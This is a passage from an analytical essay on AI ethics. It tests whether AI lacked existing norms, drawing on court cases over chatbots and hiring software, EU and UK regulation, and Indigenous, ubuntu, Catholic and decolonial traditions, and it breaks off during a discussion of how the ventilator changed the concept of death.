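Mussgnug supports the claim about the framing with reasoning and examples, not with a study of developers. The examples show people breaking norms, but they would look the same if those people had never come across AI ethics. Other factors could explain the behavior. Selling data brings in money, a survey to validate a poverty measure takes months, and a computer scientist may never have heard of differential diagnosis.

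Enforcement also matters, since the lenders that Black and colleagues studied looked for discrimination mainly because examiners did. The Zurich researchers on Reddit, by contrast, knew the forum's rule and broke it. In both cases, people's behaviour depended little on whether they thought AI was new moral ground.

The claim about attention also has exceptions. *The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* (2024) points readers to the American Psychological Association's code and calls for similar standards of competence, informed consent and confidentiality for language models. One could test the claim by counting how often papers on AI ethics in medicine cite medicine's professional codes.

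Testing the claim about excuses would take an experiment. Researchers could ask several hundred professional developers to write a specification for a chatbot that advises people on depression. Half would first read a page presenting AI as a new field that needs its own principles. The others would read an equally long page presenting the chatbot as a newcomer to mental health care. Within each group, a random half would also receive the relevant professional standards, and a random half would get twice as long to finish. Psychologists who didn't know which page a developer had read would count the standards each specification met and note any that the developer had called optional.

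If developers neglect standards mainly because they don't know them, giving them the standards should remove most of the neglect, whichever page they have read. If haste is the cause, more time should help. The framing would have its own effect if developers who had read the first page still met fewer standards than the others, even with the standards and enough time to use them. A short experiment can't reproduce a company's need for revenue, so researchers would also have to follow real product teams and record the reasons they give for leaving a norm out.

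Until someone has such results, money and weak enforcement look like better explanations for most of the neglect. The framing may still help companies defend that neglect afterwards, which would be enough to make the framing harmful.

### What integrative AI ethics asks of a developer

Mussgnug's remedy, integrative AI ethics, applies whichever explanation is right. It treats an AI system as part of the practice where it is used, such as mental health care or education, so that its makers answer to the norms of that practice from the start. They may depart from a norm if they can show what is wrong with it. Mussgnug accepts that some questions are specific to the technology and that some rules should apply across contexts, but wants ethicists to put moral preservation ahead of moral innovation more often than they do now.

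This is fairly clear for a company that sells a diagnostic tool, but much less clear for the maker of a foundation model, which is trained on very broad data and used for all kinds of work. Mussgnug replies that such a developer must respect the norms of every context where people use the model. We expect the same of a person who teaches during the week and goes to church on Sunday. A developer could train the model to adapt to each setting, make separate versions for different professions, or prohibit some uses. Mussgnug calls this "a tall order but not unreasonable".

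Checking a model against professional codes is certainly a large task. Anichkov and colleagues collected 53 Russian-language codes with 3,712 clauses. They read 745 of the clauses closely and judged that a piece of writing could violate only about one in five, so a chatbot needs checking against far fewer. An AI agent that can also send payments or change records could break many of the others. Their software generates test requests from the text of a code, so a developer could automate much of the checking, but would have to repeat it after every change to the model or its settings. Two of the models they tested refused half as many improper requests with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

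Mussgnug doesn't say how to divide the work between the company that makes a model and the companies that build products with it. A model's maker can't know every hospital's procedures, and a hospital usually can't retrain the model. It seems reasonable to expect the maker to ensure that the model never abandons a suicidal user, since people will confide in it whatever its purpose. A company that sells a counselling app should take on the rest of a counsellor's duties, including confidentiality.

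A further difficulty, as Asscher and Musolesi point out, is that people now use AI for work they would never have hired a professional to do. If a chatbot had to meet every psychiatric standard, it might have to examine someone who only asked why she feels low, or refuse to answer her. A more workable rule would tie the chatbot's duties to what it offers. If it tells her that she has bipolar disorder, it should first have ruled out the alternatives, as a psychiatrist would. If it explains what bipolar disorder is and suggests that she see a doctor, it should be accurate and discreet but need not carry out a full assessment.

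## Which laws already applied to AI?

A professional code usually binds only members of the profession, but most laws bind anyone who does what they describe. A company that employs no therapists still has to obey the law on discrimination, false statements and dangerous products. Several people have sued over AI under laws like these, and their cases are a good test of the claim that AI had no rules.

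### What US officials announced in 2023

In April 2023 the heads of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that they would apply existing law to automated systems. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote that their legal powers covered new technologies "just as they apply to other practices." The consumer bureau had already warned lenders that they could not excuse a breach of credit law by calling their technology too complex, opaque or new. The FTC had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

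According to a note at the end, the statement created no new rights and was not enforceable. Officials could still enforce the statutes behind it, so the statement was mainly a notice to companies that they were being watched.

Officials have since withdrawn much of that attention. Law360 reported that the EEOC took its AI documents off its website in January 2025, days after President Trump ordered a review of the previous government's AI policies. The National Law Review noted that the obligations remain. That September, an internal memo told EEOC offices to close all pending complaints based solely on disparate impact, according to 2LT International News' *Critics warn EEOC retreat weakens protections against algorithmic bias* (2025). Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the FTC has also given up such claims. This matters a great deal for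 AI because bias in a hiring program is often unintended. Workers can still sue, but without the EEOC's money or its power to demand documents.

Some state attorneys general have taken the same position. Massachusetts advised companies in April 2024 that its consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws applied to AI, and New Jersey and California issued similar guidance in January 2025. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over an automated lending model that the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement shows that a state can enforce existing law after federal officials lose interest, though it isn't a court ruling.

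### A promise from Air Canada's chatbot

The Air Canada case involved less money and simpler law. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the same website, claims could not be made after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

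Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 it found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

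The rule comes from a British case of 1963 about a bank's careless reference for one of its customers. The tribunal could apply it without asking how the chatbot worked. However, the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. In the 1963 case, the bank escaped liability because it had disclaimed responsibility for the reference, so a company that clearly warns customers not to rely on its chatbot may do better than Air Canada did.

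### Rejected by Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that the federal laws he relied on bind employers and employment agencies, and that it only sold software.

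Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case on that ground in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and earlier courts had asked what work the employer handed over, not how the agent did it. In a 1982 case, a court held an outside administrator liable for a retirement plan whose tables led to higher payments for men than for women. Lin thought it would be absurd if the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

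She also put to Workday a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employer doesn't know, so it has not discriminated on purpose, and if the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable. Lin saw no need "to wait for a legislative fix", because Congress had dealt with the problem when it included agents. But she rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers.

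At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the 1967 law on age discrimination (HR Dive, 2026), although two federal appeals courts had decided that they can't. Those two rulings leave a gap in protection for applicants in the states the courts cover, but the gap is the same whether a person or a program rejected them.

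In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims against Workday under California law, and a claim that its software screened out disabled people by using signs of illness such as gaps in employment. Workday replied that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

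Workday asked the court in November 2026 to break up the group of 15,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, it will probably be because applicants can't show what the software did to them. That is a serious weakness in the law's protection even when the rule is clear, since many people never learn that an employer used AI at all.

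Some states have restated the old rule specifically for AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, that bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Lin's order suggests that this defence was always weak under federal law, so the Connecticut law mostly removes doubt about whether it could succeed.

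### Is a chatbot a product?

The third case raised a harder question, whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long and intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. One of her claims was for product liability, under which the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if it was not careless. The company objected that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

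In May 2025 the judge let the claim proceed. She treated the app as a product where the harm came from design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not where it came from ideas or expressions within the app. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) traces this reasoning to earlier lawsuits over social media. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly helped to build the underlying model into the app. So product law already had a way to divide responsibility between the company that makes a model and the one that sells an app. Mussgnug leaves open how to divide it.

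The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the ruling was badly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that product liability is for physical goods, and that one can't discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses. This objection has some force, since a character's insistence that she is a real person could be a faulty design or a line of fiction. The judge also declined to decide, at that stage, whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. This is a conceptual muddle in Moor's sense, because it is unclear how far the rules for products apply and how far the rules for speech do.

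No court will decide the question in this case, because Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). The question will come up again, because a North Carolina couple have brought a product liability claim against Google over its Gemini chatbot on their daughter's school laptop.

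The European Union's first Product Liability Directive, from 1985, covered movable goods and electricity, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The revised directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. People can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A court may presume that a product is defective if its complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

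The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover content such as the text of an e-book. European courts may therefore face the same problem as the judge in Florida when someone blames a chatbot's words for harm. On compensation, the EU chose to update an old general law. It also considered a separate directive on liability for AI, but the European Commission dropped it in 2025.

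### Where the law stops short

Health privacy in the United States has a clearer gap. Mussgnug writes that HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, is "not enforced" for mental health AI, but more often the law doesn't apply. HIPAA binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient data for them. It normally protects what a patient types into a counselling chatbot that her clinic gave her, but normally not what she types into the same chatbot if she downloads it herself.

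Other laws cover some of this. In 2023 the FTC ordered BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online, to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with Facebook and other advertisers after promising to keep it private. The FTC relied largely on a general ban on deceiving consumers, which is less useful against a company that discloses the sharing somewhere in its terms.

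The gap Altman described in keeping conversations out of court is also real. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant had produced with Anthropic's Claude while preparing his defence. Rakoff applied the existing rules on attorney-client privilege and found that they did not protect the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant could not expect confidentiality under Anthropic's terms.

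Illinois enacted a new law on AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy there, and companies may not provide it through AI. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, if they review the results, for some other support, but not to make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The fines partly address Mittelstadt's worry about sanctions, since the state can now punish a company that has no licence to lose.

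The rule is not very new, because Illinois already expected therapists to be qualified. But a ban is a blunt way to apply that expectation to AI. It prohibits AI therapists that work well along with those that don't, and a company may try to avoid it by calling its chatbot a wellness coach.

### One law for AI, or many regulators?

Mussgnug suggests that the EU's AI Act of 2024 reflects the same preference for new norms that he finds in AI ethics, because it sets up "novel cross-sectoral regulatory landscapes." Much of the Act fits this description. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and gives the makers of general-purpose models separate duties. It also requires risk management, records, human oversight and data-quality checks for high-risk systems, whether they mark exams or assess loans.

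The Act gives existing law a larger role than Mussgnug implies. It leaves data protection law in place and states that it complements the rules on consumers, workers and product safety. A system that meets the Act's requirements can still be illegal under another law. The Act also distinguishes between the contexts in which AI is used. Its list of high-risk uses is organised by area, including hiring, education, credit and border control, and a medical AI system generally counts as high-risk if medical device law already requires an outside body to check it. The method of testing a product before sale comes from older EU safety law. The Act doesn't specify what a good diagnosis or a fair exam requires, so a developer still has to learn that from doctors and teachers.

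The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for most high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, Europeans depend on the older laws that the Act was meant to supplement.

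Britain chose a design much closer to integrative AI ethics. In a 2023 white paper, the government proposed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and left the work to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection. They would interpret five common principles, including safety and fairness, for their own sectors, at first with no new legal duty to do so. A financial regulator already knows how banks mistreat customers, so it can ask better questions about a bank's AI than a new office could.

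This works only where a sector has a strong regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, pointed out in 2023 that recruitment had no regulator of its own. Therapy is also weakly regulated. Anyone in Britain may work as a "psychotherapist" or "counsellor", because the law does not protect those titles, so few existing legal duties apply to a chatbot that offers therapy. The EU's approach at least guarantees some minimum in such sectors. Under the Act, for example, companies must design chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious.

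### Acts and actors

It is not generally true that AI had no rules. Courts had rules for careless statements, discrimination and dangerous products, and applied them to chatbots and hiring software without first developing an ethics of AI. Mobley and Garcia won only early rulings, so their cases show that the old laws can apply but don't establish that the companies broke them.

The claim is partly true of rules that depend on who someone is. Liability for careless statements can apply to anyone, but HIPAA binds only certain organisations, and only certain professionals can keep a client's secrets from a court. When a company does similar work but falls outside the right category, its users can lose protection even though nobody decided to remove it. This problem did not arise in Mobley because Congress had included "any agent" in its definition of an employer. No such phrase protects people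 who confide in a chatbot, but legislators who want to protect them can start from the legal duties therapists already have.

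## Whose moral traditions does the framing leave out?

Religions, philosophical traditions and Indigenous peoples had moral norms long before AI, but most AI guidelines draw on few of them. Some critics compare this omission to the way colonial powers treated inhabited land as empty. Mussgnug makes the comparison in passing, describing AI as an "ethical terra nullius" that philosophers hope to conquer.

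### Land belonging to no one

*Terra nullius* is Latin for land belonging to no one. Under nineteenth-century international law, a state could acquire territory by occupying it only if the territory was terra nullius. In *Western Sahara* (1975), the International Court of Justice unanimously held that Western Sahara was not terra nullius when Spain colonised it in 1884. The inhabitants were nomads, but they were socially and politically organised, with chiefs who could represent them. Spain had made agreements with those chiefs.

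In Australia the British took the land without seeking agreement, although James Cook's journals mention its inhabitants. According to OERu's *dispossession and terra nullius*, the term "terra nullius" was not at first used to justify colonisation, and the Privy Council in London applied the doctrine retrospectively in 1889. Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people, from islands in the Torres Strait, later went to court over their land, and in 1992 the High Court of Australia held that their rights to it had survived colonisation. Justice Brennan, quoted in NFSA's *Brennan On The Doctrine Of Tenures*, rejected an "enlarged notion of terra nullius" that covered inhabited land and depended on regarding the inhabitants as "too low in the scale of social organization" to have rights in land.

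The comparison with AI works best for this enlarged notion. The colonists could see that Australia had inhabitants but did not recognize the inhabitants' rules as law. Similarly, someone who calls AI uncharted may know that hospitals have rules and still not count them as rules for AI. The people who were there first then have to argue for their rules on terms set by the newcomer.

But the comparison fails in two respects. Colonial governments could extinguish a people's title to land, whereas doctors remain bound by medical confidentiality even if an AI ethicist ignores it. The professions whose norms Mussgnug defends are also mostly wealthy and well organised. Psychiatrists can lobby a legislature, while the Meriam people waited more than a century for a court to recognise their title.

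The comparison to terra nullius fits better when companies take data from Indigenous peoples. Katharina Ruckstuhl, a Māori scholar at the University of Otago, reports that some scholars now speak of *datum nullius*. If a company copies a people's recorded stories without asking, it is taking something that others have a claim to. Even here, Rakesh Kumar warns that "digital terra nullius" can be too metaphorical or too determinist, and he would rather tie the phrase to particular places and times.

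### Who wrote the guidelines

Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected in 2019, nearly two-thirds came from the United States (20), the European Union (19) and Britain (14). Japan came next with four, and no African or South American country had a document of its own in the collection. In Corrêa and colleagues' later survey of 200 documents, about two-thirds came from North America and Western Europe.

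Both teams were limited to languages they could read, so they probably missed some guidelines. The figures are also getting old, as they predate the continental AI strategy that the African Union endorsed in July 2024. We also can't tell whose ideas are in a document from where it was published, since a ministry in Nairobi can copy the OECD's principles and a committee in Brussels can read African philosophy.

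In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) studied what AI ethics researchers write about. They collected all 535 papers from the field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 to 2021, and analysed 526 of them by reading the abstract, introduction and closing sections. Two people independently classified 91% of the papers, with strong agreement.

The team counted a paper as concrete if it dealt with an existing use of technology or with particular people, and as abstract if it relied on thought experiments, universal principles or mathematical definitions. By this test, 52% of the papers were concrete, and the share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. The team also recorded how far each paper dealt with unequal effects on different groups. 40% mentioned no effect of algorithms on people, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only briefly,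 mostly without naming anyone who was affected. The share of papers that engaged substantially with unequal effects rose from 12% to 37% over the four years.

These figures are good evidence that many papers passed over the people whom AI may harm, but weaker evidence about moral traditions, which Birhane and colleagues did not count. They also argue that Black feminism, care ethics, and African and Asian philosophy remain marginal in AI ethics, but they base this on their reading of the field. They had trouble classifying a paper on China's social credit system, which discussed good and bad conduct and the rewards for it. They admit that it was hard to fit into the "fairness" template that most of the conference papers follow.

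### Māori data sovereignty

Data sovereignty usually means that data is subject to the law of the country where it is stored. Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network, holds that Māori should govern Māori data wherever it is stored. Its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) define Māori data as information about or from Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments. Under these principles, collecting Māori data requires free, prior and informed consent, and collective rights prevail over individual rights in some contexts.

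Many Māori regard data such as a tribe's stories as a *taonga*, a treasured possession that people hold in trust for later generations. Privacy law mostly protects identifiable individuals. A company can often satisfy it by removing names, but this would not end the tribe's claim to its stories.

The norm changes who can give permission. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018 for the Te Hiku project. If only individual consent mattered, a company could have approached the speakers one at a time. Instead, the community kept the data from companies and insisted that any project using the recordings directly benefit Māori and that Māori carry it out.

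New Zealand's government has accepted part of this. The Waitangi Tribunal investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. In 2021 the Tribunal found that the government had failed to protect Māori interests when agreeing to rules on cross-border data in a Pacific trade pact. Ruckstuhl reports that the government then changed how it negotiates such agreements, and that a 2022 law on official statistics recognises Māori interests in data.

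But a speaker who wants a company to use her voice may disagree with her tribe, and the principles give no rule for balancing her wishes against the tribe's. Other Indigenous peoples may also answer differently. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which came out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi, rejects the idea of a single Indigenous perspective. Its contributors still share some proposals, such as asking developers to see themselves as building a relationship rather than a product. They also object that most guidelines put human flourishing above all else.

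### Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a southern African ethical tradition, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi applied it to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality*, a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. Mhlambi argues that AI researchers adopted a Western view that reason is what makes someone a person, which had long helped exclude women and colonised peoples from full personhood.

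If people become persons through their relationships, a system can wrong them by damaging those relationships, even if its assessment of each individual is accurate. Mhlambi therefore objects to companies that treat people's digital lives as a commodity and to automated systems designed without marginalised communities.

Some Kenyan loan apps collected borrowers' phone contacts and called friends and relatives when a payment was late. On an individual view of privacy, the question is whether the borrower and the contacts consented. Someone reasoning from ubuntu could object to using friendships to collect debts, even if the borrower had agreed. Feminist care ethics might lead to the same objection, so the objection is not unique to ubuntu. Philosophers also disagree about how much ubuntu allows a community to demand of its members.

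### Catholic social teaching

Modern Catholic social teaching began with *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of workers. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI whose title means "old and new". They hold that only a human being can be a moral agent, and that decisions about a patient's treatment must therefore always remain with a person.

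The Vatican's norm would rule out some things that someone who judged only by results might allow. Suppose a program chose treatments for bipolar depression better than most clinicians, as one model did in a structured test. The norm would let a doctor take the program's advice but not hand over the decision, even if patients did slightly worse as a result.

When Leo XIV became pope in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. He called the challenges new but proposed to meet them with a teaching more than a century old.

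The Catholic Church already has a voice in AI ethics, as Microsoft and IBM signed a Vatican statement on the subject in 2020. It also has a part in the history of terra nullius. Fifteenth-century popes authorised Christian kings to seize the lands of non-Christians. This helped give rise to the doctrine of discovery, under which, as Ruckstuhl explains, a European Christian nation automatically gained sovereignty over lands it found. The Vatican repudiated the doctrine in 2023.

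Bringing in more traditions will not necessarily produce agreement. The Indigenous Protocol paper quotes an earlier essay that its editor, Jason Edward Lewis, wrote with three co-authors: "Man is neither height nor centre of creation." *Antiqua et Nova*, by contrast, relies on the special dignity of human beings. A developer who consulted both would still have to decide what, if anything, people owe to a machine.

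### The decolonial argument

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argue in *Decolonial AI* that adding voices is not enough. They find in AI what decolonial theorists call "coloniality", meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. For example, companies pay people in poorer countries low wages to label data. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, tested its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain.

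Mohamed, Png and Isaac propose three tactics. AI researchers should examine the assumptions and the distribution of power behind their technical work. People in powerful institutions should learn from those they usually expect to teach, which the paper calls "reverse tutelage". People should also form new political communities based on solidarity with those whom AI harms. They hope these tactics will bring AI closer to "established ethical principles", so they are not claiming that no rules exist for AI.

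A more radical view is that such reforms leave the structure in place. *Decolonisation, Global Data Law, and Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2022) holds that nobody can decolonise by building on top of old colonial systems, though it does not address these reforms directly. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang made a related objection in 2012, arguing that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and that using the word for other reforms lets settlers feel better without giving anything up. Two of the three people who wrote *Decolonial AI* worked at DeepMind, and a company like that could practise reverse tutelage for years without giving up any power.

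This objection is stronger against the word "decolonial" than against the tactics. A company that listened to Kenyans might not test its methods on their elections, which would be worth something even if it returned no land. Another difficulty is the argument's breadth. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) extends it to lithium and cobalt mining and to waste from data centres. These problems may well have a common history, but they need different remedies. Low-paid data labellers, for example, probably need a union and a labour inspector more than AI researchers who re-examine their assumptions.

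### Whose norms count as established?

Mussgnug's preference for established norms could protect some of these traditions. Mussgnug compares AI ethicists to experts who overhauled farming in the Global South without understanding why local people farmed as they did. By the same reasoning, a company that wants Māori recordings should have to justify any departure from Māori norms. But in a university or hospital, the established norms are usually the institution's own, and Māori often had little say in them.

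Since 2016 many research funders have adopted the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Indigenous scholars responded with the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, Brown, West and colleagues (2026) consider the two compatible, because FAIR data need not be open to everyone as long as the conditions of access are clear. But they add that New Zealand's universities do not know how much Māori data they hold. Where nobody can find the data, generic institutional norms apply instead, and Māori may lose their authority over it.

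Suppose a university wants to train a medical model on old research data and a tribe objects. If we start from the norms of research, the tribe has to show what is wrong with those norms, whereas if we start from *tikanga*, Māori custom, the university has to justify its plan. Mussgnug grants that established norms can rest on racism or colonial legacies, but still asks reformers to justify a change by pointing to those norms and their shortcomings. This puts the burden of justification on people whom the institution may never have consulted.

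Sometimes an institution can follow both sets of norms. The Indigenous Protocol paper cites researchers who drew on tikanga to develop procedures for handling human brain tissue in a laboratory. But when the norms conflict, consultation does not settle who decides. The judges in Mabo's case recognised the Meriam people's land rights but, as The Advocate (2022) explains, took the Crown's sovereignty as given. Ruckstuhl observes that states have often been willing to negotiate over Indigenous property but not over political authority.

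A university keeps authority in much the same way when it asks a tribe for its views and then makes the decision itself. Brown and colleagues ask for more than consultation. They hold that sovereignty over Māori data belongs exclusively to Māori, and that universities can support it but never possess it. On their view, a tribe could refuse a study that the university's ethics committee had approved.

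## When is the moral ground really new?

Whether a university follows its own rules or tikanga, it follows existing norms. Some critics argue that the most disruptive technologies leave people with no settled norms to follow. If they are right, presuming in favour of established norms makes little sense.

### The case against established norms

Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, makes this argument about contextual integrity (CI). A socially disruptive technology severely changes the norms and values of the setting it enters. Her examples include the atomic bomb, the contraceptive pill, and the firearms that reached First Nations in North America in the seventeenth century. Contextual integrity relies on the entrenched norms and values of a context. If the technology is changing both, and the new ones take years to settle, the method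 has no stable standard to apply in the meantime. Prégent concludes that the method can judge such technologies only in retrospect.

She also rules out borrowing norms from a similar setting, as Nissenbaum did when she compared web search to a library. On Nissenbaum's own account, norms have authority because a particular context shaped them, so a library's norms should have none over a search engine. Borrowing also lets people choose the answer they want. The web resembles newspapers and the Yellow Pages too, and anyone who starts from those might not see tracking as a departure from any norm. Even someone who starts from the library must choose between the librarians' code, which required strict confidentiality, and the USA Patriot Act, which let the government see borrowing records after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

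Nissenbaum concedes that entrenched norms are sometimes impossible to find, but argues that rival theories of privacy do no better in those cases. Prégent's argument depends on how many technologies are disruptive enough, and she admits she gives no threshold. Her examples suggest that disruption rarely removes every norm at once. The pill changed sexual morality, but nobody needed a settled view of sex to object when doctors failed to warn women about blood clots. She also accepts that the method works for a virtual assistant that joins an existing medical practice, which is close to the cases that worry Mussgnug. Her ban on borrowing is too strict, because a judge who followed it could not have applied a law about video rental shops to Hulu. But she is right that people have to defend their choice of comparison.

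In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2025), Diamantis considers what would happen if courts adopted contextual integrity. In a dispute between a company that collects data and someone who objects, a neutral judge would have to decide what the context is and then weigh values such as freedom, wealth, security and democracy, with no ranking among them. The vaguer the standard, the more the result depends on lawyers and experts, and the company can usually afford better ones.

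Diamantis gives the example of a public library that required a driver's licence to issue a card. If Google is like a library, its lawyers could argue that it may require one before anyone runs a search. The argument is weak because a library needs to know who has its books, while Google lends nothing. But a judge would have to ask what each rule is for to see this, and companies can pay people to argue about that at length.

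A more serious problem is that errors would accumulate in one direction, toward permitting too much. If a court wrongly forbids a data practice, the company can change it slightly and try again, but if the court wrongly permits it, people get used to it and it becomes part of the norm by which the next judge decides. A company that moves slowly enough may never depart noticeably from what people expect. Diamantis thinks a fixed standard, such as whether someone consented, resists this drift better, but concedes that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available.

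Diamantis doesn't test this prediction about courts against decided cases. The danger is probably smaller for norms that a profession has written down, since a judge can read them and ask expert witnesses what a competent psychiatrist would do. But those norms could gradually weaken too. If millions of people get used to a chatbot that names a disorder without ruling out the alternatives, they may stop expecting anyone to rule them out.

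Established norms may also have been unjust already, which is partly why Johnson objected to copying them onto every new technology. She thought, for example, that governments trying to give everyone internet access should first ask what had worked and failed in efforts to do the same for telephones.

van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, adds that a norm may last because it serves powerful people. Some harmful technologies don't break any norm at all. When coal plants were introduced, few norms dealt with environmental damage, so someone who checked only for broken norms would have found nothing wrong. In such cases, he argues, the greater danger is changing norms too slowly.

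### How strong should the presumption be?

Mussgnug calls the conservatism of integrative AI ethics "measured and conditional", and sees AI as a good occasion to reform objectionable norms. This largely answers Johnson, but it is less help against Prégent, because nobody can justify departing from a norm without knowing which norm is in force. It also does not help with the coal plant, which does not depart from any norm.

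Elizabeth O'Neill's *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* gives a fuller answer. On her definition, a context has integrity to the extent that its norms and practices advance the shared ends of the people in it. The evaluator first asks which norms a technology would disrupt, including norms that hold across several contexts, and then considers how the technology would affect what individuals want and what they want together. In the last step, the evaluator may reject their own society's aims and appeal to independent moral principles. Someone who thinks nature has value in itself could therefore condemn the coal plant even if their whole society welcomed it.

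O'Neill also varies the strength of the presumption. It is strongest for an old norm whose purpose we don't understand. It is weaker if the norm is recent, if we know what it does, or if the surroundings have changed a lot since people adopted it. She notes that some things that seem traditional, such as the nuclear family, are in some sense not very old. Large enough benefits can outweigh the presumption even for an ancient practice. An evaluator might approve of artificial wombs, for example, if they greatly improved the health of parents and infants, even though they would upset many norms about motherhood.

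This is more useful than a single presumption for someone who sincerely wants the right answer, but it would be a poor rule for a court because the last step allows almost any consideration. Van de Poel similarly worries that O'Neill's "ends" include all of a person's evaluative attitudes, even mistaken ones. He suggests it might be better to ask whether a technology supports important human capabilities.

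### What the ventilator did to death

Prégent's argument is more convincing when a technology unsettles the concepts people use to state their norms. In *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026) give three examples: the mechanical ventilator challenges the concept of death, autonomous weapons challenge the concept of responsibility, and gene editing challenges the concept of health.

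Before ventilators, a dying person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity normally stopped within minutes of one another, so doctors seldom had to ask which one determined death. By the 1960s, machines could keep the heart beating in someone whose brain had permanently stopped working, and doctors and relatives did not know what they ought to do. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, describes such patients as "dead" in terms of breathing and brain activity but "alive" in terms of the heart.

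Doctors still had to care for the living and not kill them, and they still owed no treatment to the dead. But they couldn't apply these rules until someone decided whether the patient was dead.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that the permanent loss of brain function should count as death. In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) explain that once people accepted the concept of brain death, doctors could justify switching off the ventilator, or removing organs for transplant while the heart was still beating. The concept also brought a new norm, the dead donor rule, under which removing the organs must not cause the donor's death.

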